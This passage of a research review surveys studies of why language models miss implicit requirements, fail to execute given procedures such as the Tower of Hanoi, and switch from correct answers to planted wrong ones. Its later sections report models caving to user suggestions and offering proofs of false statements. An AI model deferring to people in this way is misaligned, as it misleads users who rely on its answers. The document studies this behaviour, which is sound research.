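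The first finding therefore holds in a better test, though the bias is smaller in the strongest models. Those models also miss very few requirements when the question is a simple choice between two options. None of these car-wash studies includes GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026, so they can't show whether the newest models still make either error.

### Prompts that bring the requirement in

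If the requirement is part of a model's knowledge but has too little influence on its answer, a small reminder might be enough. The first version of Li and colleagues' paper reported this effect, with strict accuracy averaging 59.2% when the requirement was implicit and 74.5% with a slight hint.

Both figures come from rewordings of the same scenarios, but the sets can't match completely because the revised paper has 97 rewordings across three levels of explicitness, and 97 isn't divisible by three. The wording also changes in ways that have little to do with the requirement. In the safe question, the hint is the words "by myself". In a car-wash question, the hinted version only mentions that the washing happens at the car wash, while the most explicit version asks how to get the car there instead of offering a choice between walking and driving. Li and colleagues now consider these comparisons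 confounded, so the 15-point gain is weak evidence for reminders.

They also tried a more general instruction, which told the model to list the preconditions for reaching the goal before answering. The instruction doesn't state the requirement, so the model has to find it. The table shows strict accuracy without and with the instruction.

| Model | All 500 prompts | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
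|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

(The first version gave the 9-point gain to Llama 4 Scout and a gain of 6.3 points to GPT-5.4.)

Llama 4 Scout improved overall but lost about 10 points on the questions the instruction was meant to fix. GPT-5.4 improved on both these questions and the others, but its selectivity on CORE-100 fell by 0.04. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models on CORE-100, and only one of the 12 combinations helped.

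Jo's study seems to contradict this, since a similar idea produced a much larger gain. It used STAR, a framework familiar from job interviews that asks for the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Each row of the table covers 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| What the system prompt contained | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role ("expert advisor") | 0% |
| The role and a user profile | 30% |
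| The role and STAR | 85% |
| The role, STAR and the profile | 95% |
| All of these and some background on the situation | 100% |

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper reports this study's result as a rise from 30% to 85%, but the baseline was 0%. The 30% came from the prompt with the user profile, which mentioned that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway. Supplying the relevant facts therefore helped much less than making the model write down its task. With the role and STAR, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful runs and as getting the person there in the three failures.

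Jo also reports that models recovered less often from a wrong answer after using STAR, but that comparison rests on three failures in one condition and one in another. A more serious limitation is that Jo never tested an errand that doesn't require driving, such as buying a gift card. STAR might make the model better at noticing what the errand needs, or just more inclined to recommend driving. The task statements favour the first explanation, but the gift card question would have tested it directly.

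The gain also depended on the rest of the prompt. A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested STAR on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off. With the first study's short prompt, the model was right in all 100 runs. When STAR was part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from a working interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Only two of the six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there.

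Jo blames instructions in the long prompt such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to put its conclusion first. One response opened by recommending walking, then worked through STAR and correctly identified the requirement. This fits how models generate text, since reasoning written after an answer can't affect it. But Jo didn't test the long prompt without those instructions, so its length or other contents could also be responsible. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so that model may have needed it less than Sonnet 4.5 did.

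### Recognising a belief without using it

Predicting what people will do requires a similar step from a known fact to its consequence. Suppose a sealed carton of yoghurt has gone mouldy, and a shopper puts it in her basket. Anyone who realises that she doesn't know about the mould should easily predict that she will pay for the yoghurt rather than complain.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three models on SimpleToM, a benchmark of such stories. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others.) Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the model tended to favour the wrong one, probably because it used its own knowledge of the mould instead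 of the shopper's.

Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy in predicting the character's behaviour to 63.2%. Test-time training slightly adjusts the model's weights on a related question with a known answer before each test question. It reached 37.1% by itself and 69.7% with the reminder, so most of the improvement came from the reminder, which contained information the model could already work out.

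Putting the related question and its answer in the prompt did nearly as well, at 66.0%. But it lowered the model's accuracy in judging whether the character had behaved reasonably, from 26.2% to 14.0%, so improving one use of a belief doesn't necessarily improve another.

Reminders helped much less when the question required more than one step. In DynToM, a benchmark with seven or eight options per question, characters' beliefs and feelings change from scene to scene. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table listing the correct mental states. Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose only from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 19.7% to 22.0%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 13.0% to 14.5%. These models had the relevant facts but could not reliably infer the answers from them.

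The study is from October 2026, but its models have only 7 to 20 billion parameters and two of them are from 2024, so it doesn't show that a leading model would make the same mistakes.

### Naming a strategy without carrying it out

A language model may also choose the right principle but be unable to apply it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested this with questions about the Hotelling model, in which two competing firms choose where to locate and what to charge. The questions included what a rival's prices reveal about its costs.

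For three of the eight questions, GPT-5.2 judged separately whether an answer identified the right principle and whether it applied the principle correctly. Each model gave 27 answers to these questions under each prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 of its 27 answers and never applied it correctly. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, identified it in 10 and applied it correctly in 5.

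Singh tried several ways to close this gap. One prompt, called separation, told the model to state the relevant principles and derive predictions from them before deciding. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini named the right principle in 7 answers and carried out the right procedure in 7, so Singh concludes that the gap closed completely.

Equal totals don't establish that, because the two sets of seven answers may differ. The paper's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, or 4 answers out of 27, down from 8 with the plain prompt. If those are answers that named the principle without applying it, the model applied 3 of the 7 principles it named, compared with 2 of 10 before. That is an improvement of only one answer, and the gap narrowed partly because the model named fewer correct principles.

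Separation raised GPT-5-mini's average score across all eight questions by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.40. A prompt to commit to an analytical framework before starting had the opposite effect, raising GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.21 and lowering GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. Telling the models to argue against their own conclusions lowered both scores, with the largest drops on questions they had been answering well.

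GPT-4.1-mini seems to have trouble applying the right principle even after stating it. With the separation prompt, it named the principle nine times and applied it correctly once. A reminder can help a model that overlooks a fact or gives it too little weight, but GPT-4.1-mini had already written down the principle in the eight answers where it failed to apply it correctly.

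## Why do models fail to follow a procedure they are given?

A full procedure gives a model more help than a short method hint, because the model only has to carry out the steps. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that even a full procedure did not help reasoning models with long puzzles. Other researchers disagreed about whether the models had failed to understand the procedure or had only made slips while carrying it out.

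### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method is to move everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the rest on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 and ten need 1,023.

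Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding into the one empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

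In every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of token budget left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but performance still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size. They argue that carrying out an algorithm should take much less computation than discovering one, so the result suggests a weakness in following logical steps.

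The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi may not have helped because the models already knew it. The researchers added Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, partly to address this possibility, but the algorithm didn't help there either. Finding a method therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle in either puzzle, and it remains unclear what went wrong when the models tried to carry it out.

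### Did the models run out of room?

Critics first blamed the failures on limits on output length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, and solving the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes 8,191 moves. That leaves fewer than eight tokens per move, barely enough to write it down. Shojaee and colleagues later removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the paper.

But the models began to fail long before they ran out of tokens. With eight disks, they had about 250 tokens per move, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. With ten disks, it usually came within the first 100 or so moves.

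Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. With ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

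The critics had a better case on River Crossing. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The first version of the Apple paper included such cases, which Shojaee and colleagues have since removed. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which took up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so puzzles with longer solutions aren't always harder.

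### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable model will probably make a mistake if a task is long enough. If each move succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing L moves without a mistake is p^L.

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

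A model that gets 99 moves in 100 right would solve about half of the six-disk puzzles and almost none of the ten-disk ones. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But the paper also gives the formula above, which produces an abrupt collapse from a constant error rate per move.

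A constant error rate per move would also explain why the first mistake comes early. At a rate of 1%, it comes at move 100 on average, however long the full solution is. But the rate can't have been the same for every puzzle, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks and after more than 100 with ten.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with normal sampling, which gave 18.2% accuracy at that size. This is good evidence against random token choice as the main cause of the failure, but it doesn't rule out small errors in general, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

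In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that models fail to follow a procedure because their attention is imprecise. Each step of a simple procedure depends on only a few earlier tokens, but the model also pays a little attention to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors accumulate as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold.

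Their formula describes the largest error in a run as having q independent parts, where q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. Each part follows a bell curve, and its typical size grows in proportion to the task's length, c. The formula for accuracy is equivalent to

accuracy = P(χ²_q < q / (r c²))

where χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q standard normal variables and r is a noise rate. The researchers estimate r and q separately for each model and task.

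They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, a model had to list the first c moves of a ten-disk solution. The prompt contained an algorithm, and the disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution would not help. To identify the disk to move, the model had to write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk visits the pegs in a fixed order.

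For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best fit is r = 0.000075 and q = 3. The table compares accuracy under this fit with accuracy under independent slips, with the slip rate chosen so that the two match at 120 moves.

| Moves | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99% | 76% |
| 120 | 57% | 57% |
| 240 | 13% | 33% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays almost perfect at first, then falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Raju and Netrapalli report that this pattern fits their data well and that a model of independent errors does not. The formula p^L, which assumes each of L steps succeeds independently with probability p, is therefore only a rough guide to accuracy.

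The formula gives an accuracy of around 60% when c equals 1/√r, which is about 115 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's figure is surprisingly low, since in Apple's test it sometimes solved the ordinary eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves. The shuffled labels and the binary method probably made the task harder than the familiar version.

### What the fit says about understanding

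Steady noise would produce the same curve, so a sudden collapse is not, by itself, evidence that a model has lost track of the rule. But the good fit doesn't show that the model understood the rule either. A model following a slightly wrong rule, one that gives the right move in all but a few rare positions, would also fail more often on longer runs, and a curve with two adjustable parameters might fit those failures equally well.

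It also doesn't establish how the errors accumulate. Raju and Netrapalli assume that errors from different tokens tend to reinforce one another. If they assume instead that these errors are unrelated, the formula fits about as well, but with values of q that are harder to interpret.

The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, but it did fit when the prompt prescribed a specific algorithm for adding the digits. The researchers suspect that without this instruction, the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, prescribing the algorithm did change how the model worked.

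Another prompt in the study raised accuracy by helping the model keep track of digit positions. The task was to multiply 7,869 by a longer number. The prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, which labels each digit's position with a power such as x³. According to the fitted formula, the length at which accuracy drops to around 60% rose from about 7 digits to 16. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original prompt, that length was 11 digits. The new prompt also told the model to check its conversions carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

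### Choosing a move and updating the board

A model solving a puzzle can fail by choosing the wrong move, or by choosing the right one and then losing track of the pieces. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) separated these failures by requiring models to write down the move and the resulting position at every step. The prompts contained the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the models had no tools.

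In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini mostly erred by choosing the wrong disk or peg. In Checker Jumping, it usually chose the right move but wrote the new position incorrectly. It tended to leave out a red checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. These copying mistakes are little evidence of whether a model understood the strategy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, much as Raju and Netrapalli labelled the digits, but have not tested this.

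Asking for one move at a time generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. Each request contained the strategy and the current position but none of the earlier moves, so past reasoning could not interfere. However, GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could make several moves per request.

Splitting a task does not reduce the number of moves that have to be right, which may be why it did not rescue Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier test. Voting can reduce the error rate for each move. Suppose a model answers repeatedly until one move leads by three votes. If it is wrong 8% of the time, always in the same way, the wrong move wins with probability

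1 / (1 + (0.92/0.08)³) ≈ 0.0007

o4-mini's highest error rate on any single move of the Tower of Hanoi was 8% with up to 12 disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used single moves and voting to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves.

Voting increases errors when the model is wrong more often than it is right. At an error rate of 60%, the wrong move would win the vote 77% of the time. Checker Jumping has a few hard steps like this, though the models almost never fail on most of the others. Different models also struggle with different steps, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the puzzle.

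Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context at these points. The model first answers several times, and if all the answers agree, it makes that move. Otherwise, it writes out the next eight moves several times, starting from the current position and from the one before. LEAD then chooses the disputed move by a vote across these sequences. The table shows how often o4-mini solved Checker Jumping.

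| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Single moves | Single moves with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Extra context helped GPT-5.2 on one hard step. The model got the step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The strategy in the prompt and the correct move were the same each time. A model's failure at a step is therefore weak evidence that it cannot follow the rule.

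This reliability required more tokens. For 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for single moves with voting.

### Newer models and tools

Models released after the Apple paper can solve larger puzzles but still fail at some size without tools. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size. In Pushkin and Abbé's study, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort needed LEAD to solve Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour (323 moves), which it did in 80% of runs. These studies don't include the leading models of late 2026.

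Most of the difficulty disappears when models can use tools. Lawsen's reply to the Apple paper, cited by Pushkin and Abbé, reported that the same models could write a short program that printed the complete solution. On competition maths, *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) found that running code let a model complete large searches that were still difficult for much bigger models working only in text.

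Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, comparing this to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand so that the teacher can test their understanding. But a correct program solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, which is arguably better evidence of understanding than a thousand correct moves. This evidence is weaker than it would be for an unfamiliar puzzle, since a model could have memorised the program. For someone who just wants the right answer, asking for a program is clearly better.

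### When worked examples mislead

Demonstrations provide a procedure by showing it applied to another problem, so the model has to work out which parts apply to the new one. They were the most effective prompts in the early chain-of-thought experiments, but the benefit could be narrow. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that demonstrations helped substantially on block-stacking problems only when they closely matched the type of problem, and that the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

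Good demonstrations can harm the performance of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-distilled families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For each question, they found similar problems in a large collection and added them to the prompt with full solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

Accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks, and adding more examples generally lowered it further. On AIME 2025, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one and by 4 to 8 with three. The example solutions are long, and the main comparison is with a prompt that has no examples, so some of the loss may come from the added length rather than the content.

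Wang and colleagues identify two ways the examples misled the models. The first is copying from a problem that looks similar. In their illustration, the example uses the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, and its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new question asks for eight-digit numbers that use each of these digits once and are divisible by 22. The model reused the two groups adding up to 18, applying the split to the digits in odd and even positions.

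That conclusion is correct, so the illustration is better evidence of borrowed reasoning than of a borrowed mistake. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, and a difference of 22 would require four different digits that add up to 7, which is impossible. Both sums must therefore be 18. The model did not justify this step, and it also ignored the requirement that the last digit be even.

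Second, models can fail to adapt a useful method to a new question. In one case, a model was given an example that lists every pair of neighbours a rule forbids. The new question involved a row of 16 chairs where no three people may sit side by side. The model should have listed the forbidden groups of three chairs, but it kept the example's rule and forbade any two people from sitting together. With eight people, the correct rule allows 2,907 ways to choose the chairs, while the model's rule allows only 9.

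One partial fix was to let the model reason with the example in the prompt, then remove the example before the model answered. This did better than ordinary prompting with one example but worse than prompting with none. A more elaborate method has the model compare the example with the new problem, write down which ideas carry over, and solve the new problem using only those notes. It raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48%. Some of this gain may come from the extra computation. With three rounds of self-correction added, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 50% to 60%, but taking the most common of 32 ordinary answers reached 62%.

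### Applying a student's mistake

Models can also fail to follow a very short procedure when it conflicts with what they have learned. Tutors need to follow such procedures to predict a student's next mistake. For example, a student who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is adding the numerators and the denominators separately, and will probably do the same with other fractions.

*MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented mistakes of this kind into small programs that generate the answer a student would give. In one test, the model has to apply a mistake described in the prompt. For example, a student who believes that √(a² + b²) = a + b has to evaluate √(x² + 4) at x = 3. The correct answer is √13, but the student would answer 5. In other tests, the model sees a wrong answer without a description of the rule and has to predict the same student's answer to a different kind of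 problem.

| Task | Average accuracy of nine models |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Apply a faulty rule described in the prompt | 32.3% |
| Infer the rule from one wrong answer and apply it to a different kind of problem | 40.5% |
| The same, with the student's working shown | 46.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B solved 63.8% of the problems correctly, but when told the student's faulty rule, it gave the student's answer only 6.7% of the time. Accumulated slips are unlikely to explain the low score, because applying the rule often takes only two or three steps. Qwen3-80B-Think did much better, giving the student's answer 53.9% of the time, but this was still well below the 70.1% of problems it solved correctly.

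Chen and colleagues suggest that descriptions with words like "distribute" or "cancel" leave the model to decide where the faulty step applies, while an example shows where. The advantage of examples did not hold for Llama-3.3-70B, which did better with a description than with a single wrong answer. The example tests also cover only the 77 mistakes that can appear in more than one kind of problem.

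Chen and colleagues' other explanation is that training pushes models towards correct answers, which makes it hard for them to be wrong on purpose. Clearer instructions would help if the problem is vague descriptions, but they might not overcome a trained habit. Testing models on invented operations, which have no correct version to fall back on, could help separate the two explanations.

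## When does a suggested answer override the model's own?

Models have trouble giving a wrong answer on purpose when they must follow a student's faulty rule to reach it. Yet many of them give up a correct answer when the prompt simply states a wrong one. A misleading task instruction can change which question a model answers, but an answer hint leaves the question alone. If the model switches to a wrong hinted answer, the hint outweighed whatever the model would otherwise have relied on. (Whether the model admits this is a separate matter.)

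Correct hints can raise accuracy without improving reasoning. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 AIME problems, which are not multiple-choice. The model scored 17.5% without a hint, 47.9% when the prompt said that a professor had given the correct answer, and 70.8% when the answer appeared as leaked "restricted data". But when the professor's hint gave the answer as an expression requiring two operations, accuracy reached only 25.5%, although evaluating the expression is much easier than solving the problem.

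Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a wrong hint matters. GPT-4o scored 18.9% on AIME when given the professor's wrong answer, but it had solved only 17 problems without the hint, so its accuracy could not fall far. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the same kind of hint lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 68.0% to 44.9%, while GPT-4o's rose from 67.7% to 72.7%.

These percentages exclude responses in the wrong format, so they understate a large drop in correct answers. On AIME, the wrong hint reduced Gemini's correct answers from 50 to 22 out of 100 responses. Its accuracy fell only from 68.5% to 62.9% because that measure counts only usable responses, of which there were 73 without the hint and 35 with it.

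### The same claim under different labels

A more direct measure is how often the model gives the hinted answer. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, used 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They picked one wrong option for each question and put a line such as "Reference: The answer is (B)" at the top of the prompt, followed by the text of that option. Only the label in front of the claim changed. The prompt asked for just a letter, with no reasoning. Their measure is

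adoption rate = (answers that match the planted wrong option) / (number of questions)

| Model | Accuracy without the claim | Adoption under "Instruction:" | Adoption with no label | Adoption under "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 95.6% | 72.4% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 74.8% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 81.2% | 61.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 85.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |

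GPT-5.5 answered 73 questions incorrectly without the claim and adopted the unlabelled claim on 362, so one unsupported sentence replaced a correct answer on at least 289 questions. On 421 questions, GPT-5.5 adopted the claim when it was labelled "Instruction:" but not when it was labelled "Example:", and the reverse never happened.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. "Instruction: The answer is (B)" could be an order to answer B, so the 95.6% may measure instruction-following more than whether the model treats B as correct. "Example: The answer is (B)" looks like an illustration of the answer format. The result with no label and the 80.2% under "Reference:" are harder to justify.

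The meaning of the label can't fully explain adoption rates either. Llama-3-8B adopted the claim 88.4% of the time under the made-up label "Zorple:", slightly more often than under "Instruction:". All four models adopted the claim least often under "Example:".

Zhu and colleagues also put one label inside another, again using GPT-5.5. In this run, "Reference:" alone gave 82.6% adoption and "Example:" alone gave 11.0%. A reference inside an example gave 28.2%, an instruction inside an example gave 5.8%, and an example inside a reference gave 26.2%. They take this as evidence that the model responds to a label's scope rather than to a keyword. The results rule out the idea that "Reference:" triggers copying wherever it appears, but they also fit a simpler account in which the word "Example" suppresses copying wherever it appears, since adoption was low in both orders.

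The effect depends heavily on the task. When the researchers removed the option letters and asked for a short phrase, adoption of the claim fell to 15.2% without a label but stayed at 76.0% under "Reference:". When they put the claim inside a short background passage, the labels mattered much less. Adoption was 39.4% under "Reference:" and 23.2% under "Example:".

On GSM8K, GPT-5.5 never adopted the wrong answer from a misleading "previous solution". In a separate test, DeepSeek Chat adopted 7.5% of answer hints written in Chinese. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models resist a suggested answer when they have to work out their own. That is plausible, but these tests also changed the hint's wording and the answer format, and school maths is easy for GPT-5.5.

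### A few attention heads

Where in a model does a hint take effect? Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the attention heads responsible in six families of open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of cue:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
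- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- a solved example that shows the same question with a wrong answer

A model *caves* when it answers correctly without the cue but switches to the wrong option that the cue names. Models tuned as assistants caved at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue. Even a very weak suggestion can change a model's answer. When the user said "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" before naming an option, Gemma-2-2b chose that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without the cue.

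To locate the heads, the researchers ran each question with and without the cue. They then reran the cued prompt, replacing one head's output at the last token with its output from the run without the cue. If the model went back to the correct answer, that head had helped carry the cue's influence. They ranked the heads this way, then replaced the outputs of the top eight together, mostly on cases they had not used for the ranking.

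In Llama-3.1-8B (which has 1,024 heads), Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the switches across the four cue types. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In two of the models, the researchers also chose heads without using one of the cue types, and still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that cue caused. The four biases therefore share much of their mechanism, at least in these models.

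The "one circuit" description fits multiple-choice answers in most of the models tested, but not deference in general. Replacing eight attention heads reversed only 44% of switches in Qwen-2.5-14B. When models answered trivia questions in their own words, replacing the heads reversed 15.6% of switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama figure was only slightly more than replacing random heads achieved.

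### What training adds

A common explanation for this kind of deference is that human raters like agreement, so training on their ratings teaches models to agree. Gupta and colleagues could test this on Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 because the developers published versions of each model from several stages of training. The developers started with a base model, then applied supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally reinforcement learning.

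The heads were in place before any of the later training stages. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads (which control what each head attends to and what it passes on) into the fine-tuned Tulu model. Its caving rate was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after. The later training therefore hadn't stored the behaviour in those weights, though it may have changed others.

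In plain text, base models often gave up correct answers for suggested ones, and assistant training significantly reduced this in four of the six models compared. In chat format, base models appear not to do this, mainly because they rarely answer correctly in that format and so have few correct answers to give up.

Very little training is enough to make a model cave to suggested answers in chat format. After tuning on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues, the Llama-3.1-8B base model picked the cued option on 86% to 94% of prompts, compared with 80% for the Tulu model trained on 939,000 examples. These rates are high partly because the test used questions on which a related model had already caved. A model can evidently pick up this habit in chat without any training that rewards agreement.

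Reinforcement learning then made the cues somewhat stronger. In 12 of 13 tests, a cue raised the probability of the wrong option more in the final model than in the DPO model, by about 1 to 12 percentage points. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues ran each model with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. With suggested-answer cues, this moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level.

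Their first control for this swap failed in Tulu because some random sets of layers moved the effect just as far. Those sets included layer 17, which contains the main head that passes on the cue's influence. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, excluding all the layers already implicated, and none moved the effect by as much as 30%. The swap is good evidence that attention in the middle of the network matters, but weaker evidence for those six layers in particular.

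In Gemma-2-2b, cutting attention to the cue to a tenth removed 75% of the caving that a wrong suggestion added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct suggestion added. Because the intervention weakens good and bad hints about equally, it would be of little use when the person making the suggestion is often right.

### Reasoning protects arithmetic better than knowledge

The models answered immediately in the tests that located the heads and compared the training stages. Gupta and colleagues also let Tulu-3-8B reason before answering. They added the cue "I think the answer is X" to questions that the model answered correctly without a cue, both immediately and after reasoning. The table shows how often the model switched to the suggested answer.

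| Questions | Stage of training | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | DPO | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic | Final (reinforcement learning) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Knowledge | DPO | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Knowledge | Final (reinforcement learning) | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Having an arithmetic question did little to keep the model from adopting the suggested answer when it had to answer at once, so the subject alone doesn't explain when the model resists. On arithmetic, the final stage of training made Tulu more likely to adopt the suggested answer when it answered at once, but almost certain to resist it when it reasoned first.

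Gupta and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps most when the model can recompute the answer from the question. If a user suggests that 17 × 6 is 112, working through the multiplication still gives 102. A model asked which year a treaty was signed can only try to recall the date again, and the suggestion may influence what it recalls.

If this account is right, caving rates on questions whose answers a model can partly derive should fall between those for arithmetic and knowledge questions. Gupta and colleagues included some of these questions, and the rates did not fall in between. A program generated the arithmetic problems, while the knowledge questions came from existing benchmarks, so the two sets probably differ in more than whether the answer can be derived. The contrast between arithmetic and knowledge questions is large, but the explanation for it is not well established.

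Results from other models give it some support. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four benchmarks, always having them reason before answering. The models resisted hints most often on algebra word problems and switched to the hinted option much more often on commonsense questions. But a commonsense question can have two defensible options, and the hint may only decide between options the model already rated about equally.

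A better test uses only mathematics problems and compares those a model can solve with those it can't. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 competitions to ask for proofs of false but plausible statements. They then checked whether each model could solve the original problems. The table shows how often models offered a proof of the false statement.

| Model | Original problem solved | Original problem not solved |
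|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.6% | 46.8% |
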